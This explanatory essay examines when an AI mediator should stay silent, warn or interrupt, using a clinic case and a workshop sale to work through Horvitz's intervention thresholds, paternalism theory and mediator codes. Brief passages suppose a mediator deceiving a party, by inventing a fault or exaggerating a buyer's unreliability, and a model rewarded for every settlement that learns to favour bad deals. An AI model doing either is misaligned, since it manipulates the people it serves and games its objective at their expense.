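# When an AI mediator should step into a conversation between two people

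## The choice between silence, a warning and an interruption

An AI mediator is a computer system that joins a conversation between two people, called the parties, to help them talk or settle a dispute. It has no power to decide anything for them. It might be a chatbot in a text negotiation or a small robot on a clinic table. An intervention is anything the mediator says or does that a party notices, such as a gesture, a private message to one party, or a remark that interrupts someone.

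After every turn, the mediator has to decide whether to step in before it decides what to say. In *SoCRATES* (2026), a test of language models on simulated disputes, the model makes a yes-or-no decision each time a party has spoken, and writes a message in a second step only if the answer is yes. The mediator in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), an experiment with human disputants, uses two OpenAI models. A small one monitors the conversation and decides when to step in, and a larger one writes the message. The mediator's instructions are to let the participants resolve the dispute on their own if possible and to intervene if necessary, so much depends on how it interprets "necessary".

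### Two cases

A woman visits her doctor with her son, who looks after her. She speaks slowly, but she can speak. The doctor asks her how she has been sleeping, and the son answers. He answers the next two questions as well. An AI mediator between the patient and her son has to judge whether he is helping her or talking over her.

A companion is present in roughly a third to a half of adult consultations, according to *Investigating the Factors Behind Patients' Desire and Decision to be Accompanied*. Most companions help, but earlier research reviewed in *Being in Place* also describes some who act as if the patient were not in the room. Antaki and Chinn (2019) studied video of 25 health checks in *Companions' dilemma of intervention when they mediate between patients with intellectual disabilities* and found that companions' interventions ranged from giving a hint to answering for the patient.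 Chinn and Rudall (2021) studied 24 such checks in *Who is Asked and Who Gets to Answer the Health-Care Practitioner's Questions* and found that practitioners mostly put their questions to the patient, who answered promptly 70.1% of the time. Family members were more likely than paid staff to answer a question meant for the patient.

Answering for someone can help them, which complicates a mediator's choice. Ruusuvuori, Antaki and Chinn (2023), in *Companions' Interventions on Behalf of Patients*, transcribe an exchange in which a woman with a learning disability, asked what sports she enjoys, mentions tennis. Her mother waits almost a second and then explains that her daughter likes tennis but doesn't play it. The question was about exercise, so the correction mattered. People with epilepsy often cannot describe their own seizures because they are unconscious during them, so the neurologist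 has to ask someone who was watching.

In the other case, a woman is negotiating the sale of a small workshop. She holds a firm offer of $100,000 from one buyer, but after a long afternoon with a second buyer she is about to accept $95,000. Walking away from the second buyer (called an impasse) would leave her $5,000 better off.

*Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (Tuncel, Mislin, Kesebir and Pinkley, 2016) reports that a substantial proportion of people in a face-to-face negotiation reached an agreement worse than their best alternative. One of the paper's online studies tested the effect of the word "agreement" by asking 561 participants to choose between two splits of money, such as $35 for themselves and $40 for a stranger, or $40 for themselves and $36 for the stranger. When the splits were labelled "Option A" and "Option B", about 15% took the one that paid them less, and when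 the labels were "Agreement" and "Impasse", about 30% did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No*. So roughly half of the people who took the worse "Agreement" might have taken it under any label, perhaps out of generosity or inattention. A mediator cannot easily tell whether the seller is drawn to a worse deal because it is an agreement or would accept those terms anyway.

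Researchers call accepting a deal that is worse than no deal the agreement trap. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* tested this with a property sale that no price could make worthwhile for both sides, and found that teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than people negotiating alone. *The agreement bias in negotiation* (Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson, 2010) offers two explanations for the lone negotiators' bad deals, faulty judgment and a wish to be liked, and reports some support for both. The result suggests that another person's view helps, although a teammate is on the negotiator's side and a mediator is not.

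### What kind of third participant a mediator is

An arbitrator hears both sides and imposes a decision, but a mediator is a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution", as defined in the Singapore Convention, a treaty on mediated settlements (quoted in a United Nations lecture, 2025). Both roles now have AI versions. AAA-ICDR (2025), the American body that administers arbitrations, has opened an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the result and issues the award. The system had not produced an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

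An interpreter translates what each person says and keeps any opinion of it private. A party's own assistant works for one side, so the seller's assistant would tell her not to sign. The mediator serves both parties, and the buyer could fairly complain if it started acting as the seller's adviser.

Human mediators disagree about how much they may intervene, and they follow three main styles. A facilitative mediator helps the parties talk and leaves them to find a settlement that meets their needs. An evaluative mediator assesses the dispute and proposes solutions, often close to what a court would order. A transformative mediator tries to strengthen each party's voice and recognition of the other, whether or not they settle.

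An evaluative mediator might tell the seller in private that $95,000 is less than she has already been offered. A facilitative one would more likely ask what she plans to do if there is no deal today. In *Transformative Mediation* (2010), Bush and Folger, who developed the third style, want the mediator "supporting – but never supplanting" each party's decisions, and they think a mediator who tries to get people to change takes control away from them. On that view, the mediator might offer the seller a pause to think and then accept whatever she chose. In the clinic, a transformative mediator has an unusually strong reason to act, because others are speaking for the patient, and an equally strong reason to be careful not to do the same.

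Bush and Folger hold that a mediator can practise only one approach coherently at a time. But many professional mediators change style within a single meeting, and John Lande, in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework* (published by Wolters Kluwer), objects that the models rest on false assumptions and mislead both mediators and parties. The labels have at least one use for an AI mediator, because someone has to write the rules for when it should intervene, and an evaluative mediator would write different rules from a transformative one. All three styles accept self-determination, the rule that the parties reach any agreement by their own free choice, and it would be paternalistic to stop the seller for her own good without her consent.

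### False alarms and missed cases

The mediator can err by intervening when silence would have been better (a false alarm) or by staying silent when an intervention was warranted (a missed case).

Two measures describe how often a detector makes each error. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it catches. Suppose caregivers answer for patients 50 times over a week of appointments, and 10 of those times the patient wanted to answer and lost the chance. A mediator that speaks up 16 times and is right 8 times has a precision of 8/16, or 50%, and a recall of 8/10, or 80%. If it spoke up all 50 times, it would catch every real case, but its precision would fall to 20%. If it spoke up only once, in the clearest case, it would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

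Evidence from real consultations suggests that a mediator would do badly if it reacted whenever a caregiver spoke for a patient. Pino and Land (2022), in *How companions speak on patients' behalf without undermining their autonomy*, searched recordings of 85 hospice consultations for moments when a companion raised something that touched on the patient's thoughts or feelings about dying. They found 12. In their analysis, a question, a look, or a silence after the patient did not reply had called for the companion to speak each time. If they are right, a mediator that objected to all 12 would have been wrong every time.

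One of the 12 shows what such an alarm could cost. A doctor asks Lewis, a drowsy man with advanced cancer, whether he has anything else to mention, and Lewis says no. His partner Arthur keeps quiet. Only when the doctor turns to him with the same question does Arthur raise the possibility that Lewis's antidepressant dose is too low, and he checks with Lewis as he says it. A mediator that silenced Arthur could have kept that from the doctor. (Gaze is one of the signals that invite a companion in, so a mediator with a microphone and no camera would miss some of the invitations.)

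These twelve moments show that the detector must take into account what happened just before the caregiver spoke. They all come from one hospice and concern one delicate subject, so they can't be used to estimate the rate for clinics in general.

### The threshold

Precision and recall count errors but don't account for the harm they cause. Deciding how sure the mediator should be before it speaks requires comparing the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a missed case. The usual method comes from Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz was working at Microsoft Research on LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar without asking.

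Take the choice between speaking and silence first. There are four possible outcomes, because the mediator either speaks or doesn't, and an intervention either is warranted or isn't. Horvitz puts a value on each outcome and picks the action with the higher expected value. Two differences between those values are enough to settle the matter. Let B, the benefit, be how much better speaking is than silence when an intervention is warranted. Let C, the cost, be how much worse speaking is than silence when it is not. (The letters are a shorthand for differences between Horvitz's values.) If p is the probability that an intervention is warranted, speaking has the higher expected value when

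pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so the mediator should speak when

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. It is 0.5 when B and C are equal, rises to 0.8 when a wrong intervention does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and falls to 0.1 when the good is nine times the harm. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so they can be measured in any common unit.

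The threshold also changes during a conversation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. The threshold is therefore lower for the seller with her pen over the contract.

Horvitz's middle option, asking the user, creates a second threshold, and a mediator's warning does much the same. In the clinic, a warning might be a private note on the son's phone, and an interruption might be a spoken request that he let his mother answer. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

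| Action | Intervention is warranted | Intervention is not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 |
| Warning | 4 | −1 |
| Interruption | 10 | −6 |

Silence is worth 0 whatever happens. On average, a warning is worth 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, and an interruption is worth 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6. A warning beats silence when 5p − 1 > 0, or p > 0.20. An interruption beats a warning when 16p − 6 > 5p − 1, or p > 5/11 (about 0.45). So a mediator should stay silent if it puts the probability at 0.1, send a warning at 0.3 and interrupt at 0.6.

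Without the option to warn, the mediator should interrupt whenever 16p − 6 is above 0, which means p above 0.375. Being able to warn therefore makes interruptions rarer, but only if warnings do enough good. If the son ignores his phone, and a warranted warning is worth 1 point instead of 4, warning is never the best choice, and the mediator is back to choosing between silence and interruption. Warnings given at exactly p = 0.20 are false alarms four times out of five but are still worth as much as silence on average, so low precision doesn't prove that the threshold is badly set.

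### Whose costs count, and who sets the numbers

Horvitz wrote his rule for an assistant with one user, and *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) restates it for software that helps programmers. With one user, B is clearly that user's benefit, but with two parties it is unclear whose benefit to count. A mistaken interruption embarrasses the son in front of the doctor, and it may also upset his mother if she was glad of the help. The doctor is not one of the two parties but needs a correct answer. Antaki and Chinn describe the companion's dilemma as one between the patient's right to tell her own experience and the practitioner's need for information.

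In the workshop sale, if the second buyer would have paid at most $98,000, buying at $95,000 gains him $3,000 and costs the seller $5,000. Together they are worse off, so a mediator that adds up both sides' money has a reason to speak. If he would have paid up to $110,000, he gains $15,000 and she still loses $5,000, so the total rises by $10,000. The same mediator then stays silent, although the seller is making the same mistake. A mediator that checked whether each party was doing at least as well as by walking away would speak in both cases. The formula is compatible with either method.

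It also compares speaking now with never speaking. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, add the value of waiting to the comparison, because the patient may speak up for herself at the next question and the mediator will know more by then. Once the seller signs, the mediator has no second chance. Their model also forbids a system to do anything the user has not authorised, however large the benefit. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which builds on Horvitz's account of timing, observes that authority and consent were not the main focus of that line of work.

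Somebody has to choose the numbers. LookOut came with default values, which users could change, or they could set the two thresholds directly. In *ProMediate* (2025), a test of AI mediators in group negotiations, the more elaborate mediator speaks when a "motivation to intervene" score passes a preset threshold. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) caps the number of questions an agent may ask and weighs the burden of each session by how much reward the user would give up to avoid it. This way of weighing burden again assumes a single user. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) proposes letting a team accept, defer or dismiss an offer of help, which works well enough when its members agree.

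If the penalty for a mistaken interruption in the example is 12 instead of 6, the point at which interrupting becomes better than warning moves from about 0.45 to about 0.65. The son might well think 12 is too low, while his mother might think 6 is too high, and the formula doesn't determine which of them gets to choose.

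## Autonomy and paternalism when two people are involved

Many philosophers would object to simply weighing the $5,000 saved for the workshop seller against her annoyance. The workshop and the decision are hers, and on their view nobody else may step in just because she would be better off, unless she allows it. They object to paternalism, which is interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good.

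### Dworkin's three conditions

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, breaks that definition into three conditions. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good. She need not have objected, since someone who doesn't know that another person is managing her choices hasn't consented to it.

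Silence can meet all of these conditions, because Dworkin counts withholding information as interference when the person has a right to it. Suppose the seller asked the mediator to keep track of her $100,000 offer, and it learns that the offer expires at six o'clock. Its silence is paternalistic if it withholds the deadline to avoid flustering her, but not if it stays quiet because it promised both sides not to advise either. She may still have some other complaint in the second case. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, sees no moral difference here between acting and failing to act. Either way, someone steers another person's deliberation because he trusts his own judgment more than hers.

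A private warning usually isn't interference. Dworkin says the warning on a cigarette packet doesn't take away smokers' liberty or autonomy. A message reminding the seller of her other offer is much the same, since she can read it and sign anyway. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend "nudges", which change how a choice looks without forbidding anything, and Sunstein counts reminders and warnings among them. Sunstein and Thaler use the word "paternalism" more loosely than Dworkin and apply it to nudging people for their own good, which he thinks could just as well be called "benevolence".

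An open warning gives the seller the same facts, but the buyer hears them too. If the mediator mentions the $100,000 offer, it discloses something that was the seller's to reveal. A buyer who would have paid $110,000 now knows that slightly over $100,000 may be enough. The mediator has interfered with the seller's negotiation, even if its only aim was to help her.

Whether an interruption is paternalistic depends partly on who is interrupted and who benefits. If the mediator cuts the seller off as she accepts the $95,000, it interferes with her for her own sake, which is paternalistic unless she agreed to being interrupted. When the mediator cuts off the son in the clinic, it does so for his mother's sake, so it isn't being paternalistic towards him on Dworkin's definition.

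All of this depends on the reason for an intervention, and software may not have reasons. Cholbi describes paternalism by the attitudes behind it but allows that it can be unintentional, as cruelty can. For an AI mediator, it is natural to look for the reason in the rule that triggered the message and in the designers' purpose for that rule. If a rule triggers a warning when a party is about to accept less than an offer she already holds, the rule is there for her good, whatever happens inside the model.

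### The unsafe bridge

Much of the debate goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Under Mill's harm principle, society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, never solely for her own good. Dworkin points out in an early essay, *Paternalism*, that what Mill called one simple principle is really two, and that hardly anyone disputes the one about harm to others.

Mill's principle limits compulsion. He allows people to advise, instruct and persuade someone for her own good, so he would not object to most of what an AI mediator can do. He would object if the mediator locked the contract for her own good.

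Mill allows force when a man is about to step onto a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the onlooker may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether crossing is worth it, so the onlooker should warn him and then let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

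The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* identifies two problems in Mill's bridge example. The man's decision is defective because he doesn't know about the danger, and the consequence is bad. Mill relaxes his rule only where both problems are present. In the seller's case, the consequence is clearly bad, but her decision is much less clearly defective. Almost nobody wants to fall into a river, but people do take less money on purpose, perhaps because they like the buyer or think he will keep the staff on. A mediator also nearly always has time to warn someone in a conversation. Mill's argument therefore supports telling her about the other offer and then letting her decide.

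Joel Feinberg, a philosopher who wrote four volumes on the moral limits of criminal law, distinguished soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism protects people from choices that are uninformed or otherwise not really voluntary. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejected, protects competent adults even from their fully voluntary choices. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that, on Feinberg's account, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person is under duress, mistaken about a relevant fact, reasoning badly, too emotional to think clearly, or careless.

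Few choices would pass a test that strict, so Feinberg asks only that a choice be voluntary *enough*, and he requires it to be more voluntary when the harm is larger or harder to undo. If the seller has two weeks to cancel the sale, her agreement may be voluntary enough even if she is tired. The mediator has a stronger reason to check that she remembers the other offer if her signature is final.

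Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about means from mistakes about ends. A weak paternalist corrects only mistakes about means. If the seller wants as much money as possible, accepting $95,000 is a mistake about means. If she most wants to finish today, it isn't, and only a strong paternalist would tell her she is wrong to want that. The mediator therefore needs to know what she wants before it can tell whether she has made a mistake, and the obvious way to find out is to ask.

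Arneson thinks the case against hard paternalism fails. He argues that any right can protect something large or something trivial, as a right against theft covers even a spare shirt button. A seat belt rule restricts a person's control over her life far less than a government that dictates her religion. He calls it "fanaticism" to refuse to interfere when the good at stake is enormous and the interference slight. He and Feinberg were arguing mainly about criminal law, where interference can mean prison. A ten-second interruption is much smaller, so Arneson's argument is easier to accept for a mediator than for a statute, although the $5,000 at stake is not an enormous good.

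### What a second person changes

The man on the bridge endangers only himself, but the son in the clinic may be wronging his mother. Mill's principle seems to favour stepping in there, since stopping the son would prevent harm to someone else. But whether the principle supports stepping in depends on what the mother wants.

Dworkin's example of "impure" paternalism is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers who know and accept the risk. A ban on polluting the air is different, because the people breathing the air never agreed to the pollution. If the patient asked her son to do the talking, a mediator that silences him is being paternalistic towards her, as the cigarette ban is towards smokers. If she didn't ask him, silencing him is more like banning pollution, because she never agreed to his speaking for her.

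She might also object to what he is doing and still not want help. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, describes a man in a lift while an attacker saws through the cable. A passer-by could shoot the attacker, but the man is committed to non-violence and refuses to let her. Many people think she must then not shoot. Parry distinguishes this case from one where the victim agreed to the harm, as a boxer agrees to his opponent's punches, so there is no wrong to prevent.

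Parry is writing about lethal force, but the distinction also applies in the clinic. The patient may have agreed to let her son speak for her, as the boxer agrees to be punched. Or she may resent him speaking for her but still not want a machine to take her side in front of the doctor, perhaps because she has to go home with her son. If so, the mediator could be right that he is treating her badly and still not be entitled to defend her.

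Parry argues that when someone validly refuses a benefit, others may no longer cite that benefit to justify what they do, but they may still cite benefits to other people. In the clinic, the patient's refusal would mean that the mediator could no longer count her own gain as a reason to speak, which raises the threshold for speaking. It could still count the doctor's need for an accurate account of her sleep.

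Mill's approach is hard to apply to the workshop, because a sale never concerns the seller alone. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, avoids the problem by asking why someone steps in. In one of his examples, Fatima is losing her hearing but wants to go to another loud concert, and her friend Rob hides his own car keys so that she can't get there. The keys are his, so he doesn't violate her property rights. Groll thinks he still wrongs her, because a competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts purely for her own good, unless she authorises someone else to do so. (Presents and surprise parties are usually fine, he says, because we can presume people welcome them.) On this account, the mediator needs the seller's authorisation to look after her interests, even though the sale also affects the buyer.

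The buyer may also have a grievance, because a warning that saves the seller $5,000 may lose him a workshop. He can't call the warning paternalistic, because it wasn't given for his good. Mill would not have much sympathy for him either. Mill says that whoever wins a competition gains from other people's disappointment, and that society should interfere only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. On that reasoning, the buyer has no right to have the seller stay uninformed. But Mill was writing about rivals, and the buyer accepted the mediator on the understanding that it would serve them both. If the mediator used something he had told it in confidence, he could fairly call that treachery.

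The harm principle does support stepping in on her behalf if the buyer is dishonest. If he falsely tells her that the other bidder has gone bankrupt, correcting him protects her from fraud, and the mediator needs no theory of paternalism to justify it.

### When giving reasons becomes an intrusion

Philosophers have usually treated giving someone reasons as the respectful alternative to paternalism. Seana Shiffrin, whose definition Groll quotes, defines paternalism as substituting your judgment or agency for another person's, about her interests or anything else that is properly hers to control, because you think yours is better. Offering reasons avoids this because it leaves the judgment with the other person. Cholbi adds that it gives her a chance to show that her judgment is sound.

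Shiffrin's definition also covers cases that Dworkin's leaves out. Suppose the son answers the question about sleep only so that the doctor gets the facts right. He isn't acting for his mother's good, so Dworkin would not call it paternalism. But he has replaced her account of how she sleeps with his own because he thinks his is better, and that fits Shiffrin's definition. A mediator that summarised the patient's symptoms for the doctor without asking her could be called paternalistic for the same reason.

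Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone even good reasons can be paternalistic when the offer is motivated by distrust in her ability to see or weigh what matters, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is hers. Cholbi accepts much of this and adds that a lot depends on timing and tone. If you flood someone with considerations while hurrying her towards an answer, she has no chance to think them through.

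A mediator's warning may help the seller most just before she signs, but that is also when she has the least time to think about it. The mediator warns her because it estimates that she is probably making a mistake, which is close to what Tsai means by distrust.

Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, suggests a way to make paternalism less insulting, although he is writing about people and governments. A general announcement that Americans should save more is less insulting than an in-law telling you that you should. Similarly, a mediator could ask both parties, early in every negotiation, what they will do if there is no deal. The question would often be unnecessary, but it wouldn't single anyone out, and the buyer would have little reason to complain that the mediator took sides.

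Tsai's critics disagree about what is wrong with unwelcome reasons. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts his main claim but holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. If so, even a tactful reminder wrongs a seller who has asked not to be given more advice, while a blunt one may be fine if she asked for bluntness. Bondy (2024) argues that if persuasion is paternalistic at all, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of what she will know or believe. By contrast, Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats trying to persuade people on moral questions as an essential way of recognising that they can reason. If that holds for money too, staying silent because the seller probably wouldn't listen would be disrespectful.

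Respect for the person's will is the easiest of these to build into a mediator. A designer can have the mediator record whether the seller wants reminders and stop them when she says so. It is much harder to make sure that a reminder never conveys distrust.

The word "agreement" can make a worse deal more attractive, so a mediator could instead call the two outcomes "sell to the first buyer" and "sell to the second buyer". These plain labels remove a source of bad reasoning, so they largely avoid the common objection that nudges exploit bad reasoning, as automatic pension enrolment relies on people's inertia.

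Deceptive methods are worse, and Cholbi ranks them by how much of a person's reasoning they take over. If the seller wants the highest price and the mediator invents a technical fault to delay her signature, it interferes only with how she pursues her own aim. If it exaggerates the second buyer's unreliability, it changes what she thinks is worth pursuing. Hiding an offer so that she never considers it takes over even more of her reasoning.

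### Silence between unequal people

Most of these arguments treat silence as the safe default. They apply when both people can speak up, which may not be the case in the clinic. If the mediator says nothing, whoever speaks first gets the next turn, and that is rarely the person who speaks slowly.

Theories of relational autonomy start from the fact that people depend on one another. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited an influential collection on the subject in 2000, and Stoljar surveys the field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*. One strand holds that people can rely on others and still run their own lives, so the patient doesn't lose her autonomy by relying on her son. Another holds that unequal relationships can weaken a person's capacity to decide for herself, even when nobody is threatening or forcing her. In *Relational autonomy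 in feminist bioethics*, Stoljar and Mackenzie contrast the relational approach with decisional and libertarian conceptions of autonomy and explain its implications for informed consent.

The standard hard case is Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife", who willingly wears what her husband likes, moves where his job takes him, and counts her own interests as less important than his. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, so her deference seems to qualify. Many feminist philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept.

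Suppose the patient says that her son tells it better than she does. Uma Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion, so the mediator should take the patient at her word. On a procedural theory, the answer depends on whether she has reflected on the arrangement, or could. Other theorists would ask whether she thinks her own account is worth hearing. Marina Oshana looks at the power people actually have, so she might ask whether the patient could stop her son if she wanted to. For Andrea Westlund, a person can freely commit herself even to norms that subordinate her, provided that she can answer to others for the commitment, but this is difficult to test in someone who finds it hard to speak.

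The more demanding theories face a serious objection. If autonomy requires equal standing, then people in unequal relationships lack autonomy, and they lose their protection against paternalism just when others are most tempted to manage them. Narayan warns against treating women who live under constraint as dupes. The patient could have a similar complaint if a device told her son, in front of the doctor, to let her speak, because this would signal to everyone present that she can't look after herself. LSE's *Identity Threat* makes a related point about a woman whose friend is better at choosing university courses. She may accept that her friend has better judgment but not that her friend is entitled to guide her choice. An AI mediator might likewise be right about the patient most of the time and still not be entitled to act for her.

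Tsai argues that people in close relationships may sometimes interfere where a stranger may not, because they share a history, know each other well and trust each other. Unlike the son, a machine that first spoke with the patient this morning has none of these, so it should be more reluctant to overrule him than he is to help his mother. Tsai adds that people in close relationships can still be wrongfully paternalistic. The son's closeness to his mother also gives him more power over her, as well as more knowledge of her.

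The mediator can avoid some of the insult by repeating the doctor's question to the mother without commenting on her son's behaviour. She can then answer it or say that she would rather he did. This puts a little pressure on her, but it gives her a turn to speak without suggesting that she needed rescuing.

### Impaired judgment

Groll's right belongs only to competent adults, and Feinberg also sets a minimum level of competence. A mediator that wrongly judges someone incompetent could therefore justify almost any intervention. In the clinic, the obvious danger is mistaking slow speech for poor judgment. A patient with epilepsy who can't describe her own seizures doesn't remember them, which is no evidence that she can't make decisions.

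Competence also varies with the subject. The patient may be unreliable about when she last fell but still fully able to decide who should speak for her. On Feinberg's sliding scale, letting her son describe her sleep is a low-risk choice, so she needs only a modest grasp of it. If he starts agreeing on her behalf to stop a medicine, the mediator has a much stronger reason to check that she understands.

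Parry notes that doctors may give urgent treatment to a patient who can't consent at all, unless the patient left instructions refusing it. By analogy, a mediator could help a delirious patient without asking first, but it should follow what she said while she was well. It would also have to consider whether her son is better placed to help.

Being tired after a long afternoon is not enough to bring the seller under Mill's exception for people too absorbed to reflect. If it were, few long negotiations would end in a valid agreement. Feinberg's soft paternalism supports a milder response, in which the mediator gives her the facts, perhaps suggests a break, and respects what she then decides.

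### Agreeing in advance

A mediator can avoid much of this trouble by asking for permission before the conversation starts. Suppose the seller tells it in the morning to interrupt her if she is about to take less than $100,000. If it interrupts her that afternoon, it is acting on her judgment, and Cholbi holds that acting on this kind of consent is not paternalistic. He mentions psychiatric patients who sign "Ulysses contracts", agreeing while well to treatment that others may have to force on them when they are ill.

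Her permission covers only what she agreed to, so a request for private notes does not permit a remark in front of the buyer. Some philosophers justify paternalism by what people *would* agree to if they had suitable knowledge and motivation, and Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives seat belts as an example. This is a much weaker basis than actual consent for a mediator, which would have to guess what she would have said and so would again be relying on its own judgment.

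She may also change her mind when the mediator interrupts, and tell it to forget the morning's instruction because she wants to sign. Feinberg allows people to bind their future selves, so the earlier instruction could in principle take precedence. But most people who ask for a reminder don't mean to give up the power to ignore it. Unless she clearly asked to be held to her word, she authorised only one reminder.

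When both parties have consented to a mediator, one of them may later want to withdraw that consent alone. Suppose the patient and her son both agreed that the mediator could interrupt either of them. It interrupts him twice, and he tells it to stop. On Groll's account, each of them decides whether others may act for his or her own good, so the son can refuse any help meant for him. It doesn't follow that he can cancel his mother's protection. If he could, the stronger party could switch the mediator off as soon as it began to protect the weaker one. Mill adds that people should generally keep their agreements with each other, since an agreement is meant to hold even if someone's wishes change.

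The mediator can protect the mother only by listening to her son, but he may reasonably object to a machine monitoring what he says. He should at least be free to leave, and so should she. One Parkinson's care robot has a rule for asking a patient to return to the session, and any such rule has to allow for a patient who means to leave. If the son stays but refuses to let the machine listen, the mediator will probably have to stop, and the doctor should know that it has. Both parties could agree on this before they start, including who may pause the mediator or end its role, and what happens to any private message it has already sent.

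### Where the theories disagree

If the seller has forgotten the first offer, nearly everyone above would let the mediator remind her privately, as long as the buyer knew that private messages were part of the arrangement. They disagree about whether the mediator should step in when she remembers the offer.

Suppose the second buyer offers only $40,000, the sale is meant to pay for her retirement, and she still wants to sign because she is sick of negotiating. Feinberg would demand a higher standard of voluntariness for so large a loss, but if she met it, he would leave her free to sign. Arneson could support another interruption even against her wishes, and perhaps an overnight delay if the mediator had the power to impose one. Groll would say this wrongs her if she hasn't authorised it. But he thinks other reasons can outweigh that wrong, so he might accept the interruption and still think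 she was owed an apology. At $95,000, Arneson's case for a second interruption is weak because much less is at stake.

The theorists divide differently over the patient who prefers her son to speak. Narayan and Feinberg would both want the mediator to stay silent if she is competent and under no pressure. A theorist who thinks autonomy requires a sense of one's own worth would examine her reasons more closely, and might want the mediator to offer her the next question. If she then told the mediator to leave the two of them alone, Parry's argument would rule out any further intervention for her sake. If the son had just given the doctor the wrong dose of her sleeping tablets, her refusal would still stop the mediator from correcting him for her benefit alone, but the doctor's need to know the right dose would be a separate reason to correct him.

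## What codes of conduct ask of mediators, medical interpreters and AI assistants

Professional bodies have written down when mediators and medical interpreters should step into a conversation. For American mediators, the main text is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), published by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. In the standards, "shall" marks what a mediator must do, and "should" marks practices a mediator may depart from only for very strong reasons. The standards have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them.

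### Self-determination and impartiality

Self-determination means that each party makes "free and informed choices as to process and outcome". A party can exercise it at any stage, including by walking out. The word "informed" gives the mediator a reason to speak up if the workshop seller has forgotten her $100,000 offer. But the code says that a mediator cannot personally ensure that every choice is free and informed, and recommends only that, where appropriate, the mediator tell the parties that it is important to consult other professionals. In the workshop sale, the mediator might suggest that both sides have an accountant read the terms before they sign. This favours neither side, but an accountant who doesn't know about the first offer won't notice the $5,000 difference.

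The *Model Standards* define impartiality as freedom from favouritism, bias and prejudice. They also require a mediator to avoid looking partial, and they rank neither duty above the other. An AI mediator could apply one rule to everybody and still look partial. If a son talks over his mother nine times and she never talks over him, all nine interventions will go against him. The *Model Standards* do not require an equal number of interventions against each person, but the son would probably accept them more readily if the mediator had explained its rule at the start. The standards also rule out partiality based on how someone performs at the mediation, so the mediator can't take a seller's side just because the buyer negotiates better.

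A mediator must not undermine the parties' self-determination to raise settlement rates and should not accept a fee that depends on the result. A developer can create the same conflict of interest in training by rewarding a model for every settlement. The model would then learn to treat the seller's $95,000 deal as a success.

Confidentiality limits what a warning can contain. A mediator must not disclose what a party says in a private session, "directly or indirectly", unless that party consents. Suppose the second buyer has told the mediator privately that he could pay $110,000. If the mediator then urges the seller to hold out, it indirectly discloses what he said. A reminder about her own offer does not, because it uses only information she supplied. A language model that has read both sides' private messages may not keep them separate, so it would be safer for warnings to the seller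 to come from a model that never saw the buyer's messages.

### When a party struggles or is in danger

The drafters give separate instructions for a mediation that is going wrong, and they ask for different degrees of evidence.

| Problem | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A party has difficulty understanding or taking part | It "appears" so | Should explore the circumstances and possible adjustments |
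| Domestic abuse or violence between the parties | The mediator "is made aware" of it | Must take appropriate steps, including postponing, withdrawing or ending the mediation if necessary |
| Someone's conduct, including the mediator's own, endangers a proper mediation | The mediator "believes" it does | Must take appropriate steps, with the same options |
| The mediator cannot be impartial | The mediator "is unable" to be | Must withdraw |

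The mildest response needs the least evidence, much as a warning has a lower threshold than an interruption in Horvitz's method. The patient in the clinic comes under the first row. A mediator that sees her struggling to get a turn to speak can ask whether she would like more time or would rather write her answers, without having to decide whether her son is wronging her.

Abuse is harder, because people who are afraid of the other party may not say so in front of them. An AI mediator might only suspect it from the way one party speaks, and the code doesn't specify whether a 30% suspicion counts as being "made aware". The usual calculation also fails, because voicing a correct suspicion may put the frightened party in more danger. If it would, speaking is worse than silence, and no probability of abuse would justify an open interruption. The mediator would need a private way to reach the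 person, or a human to call.

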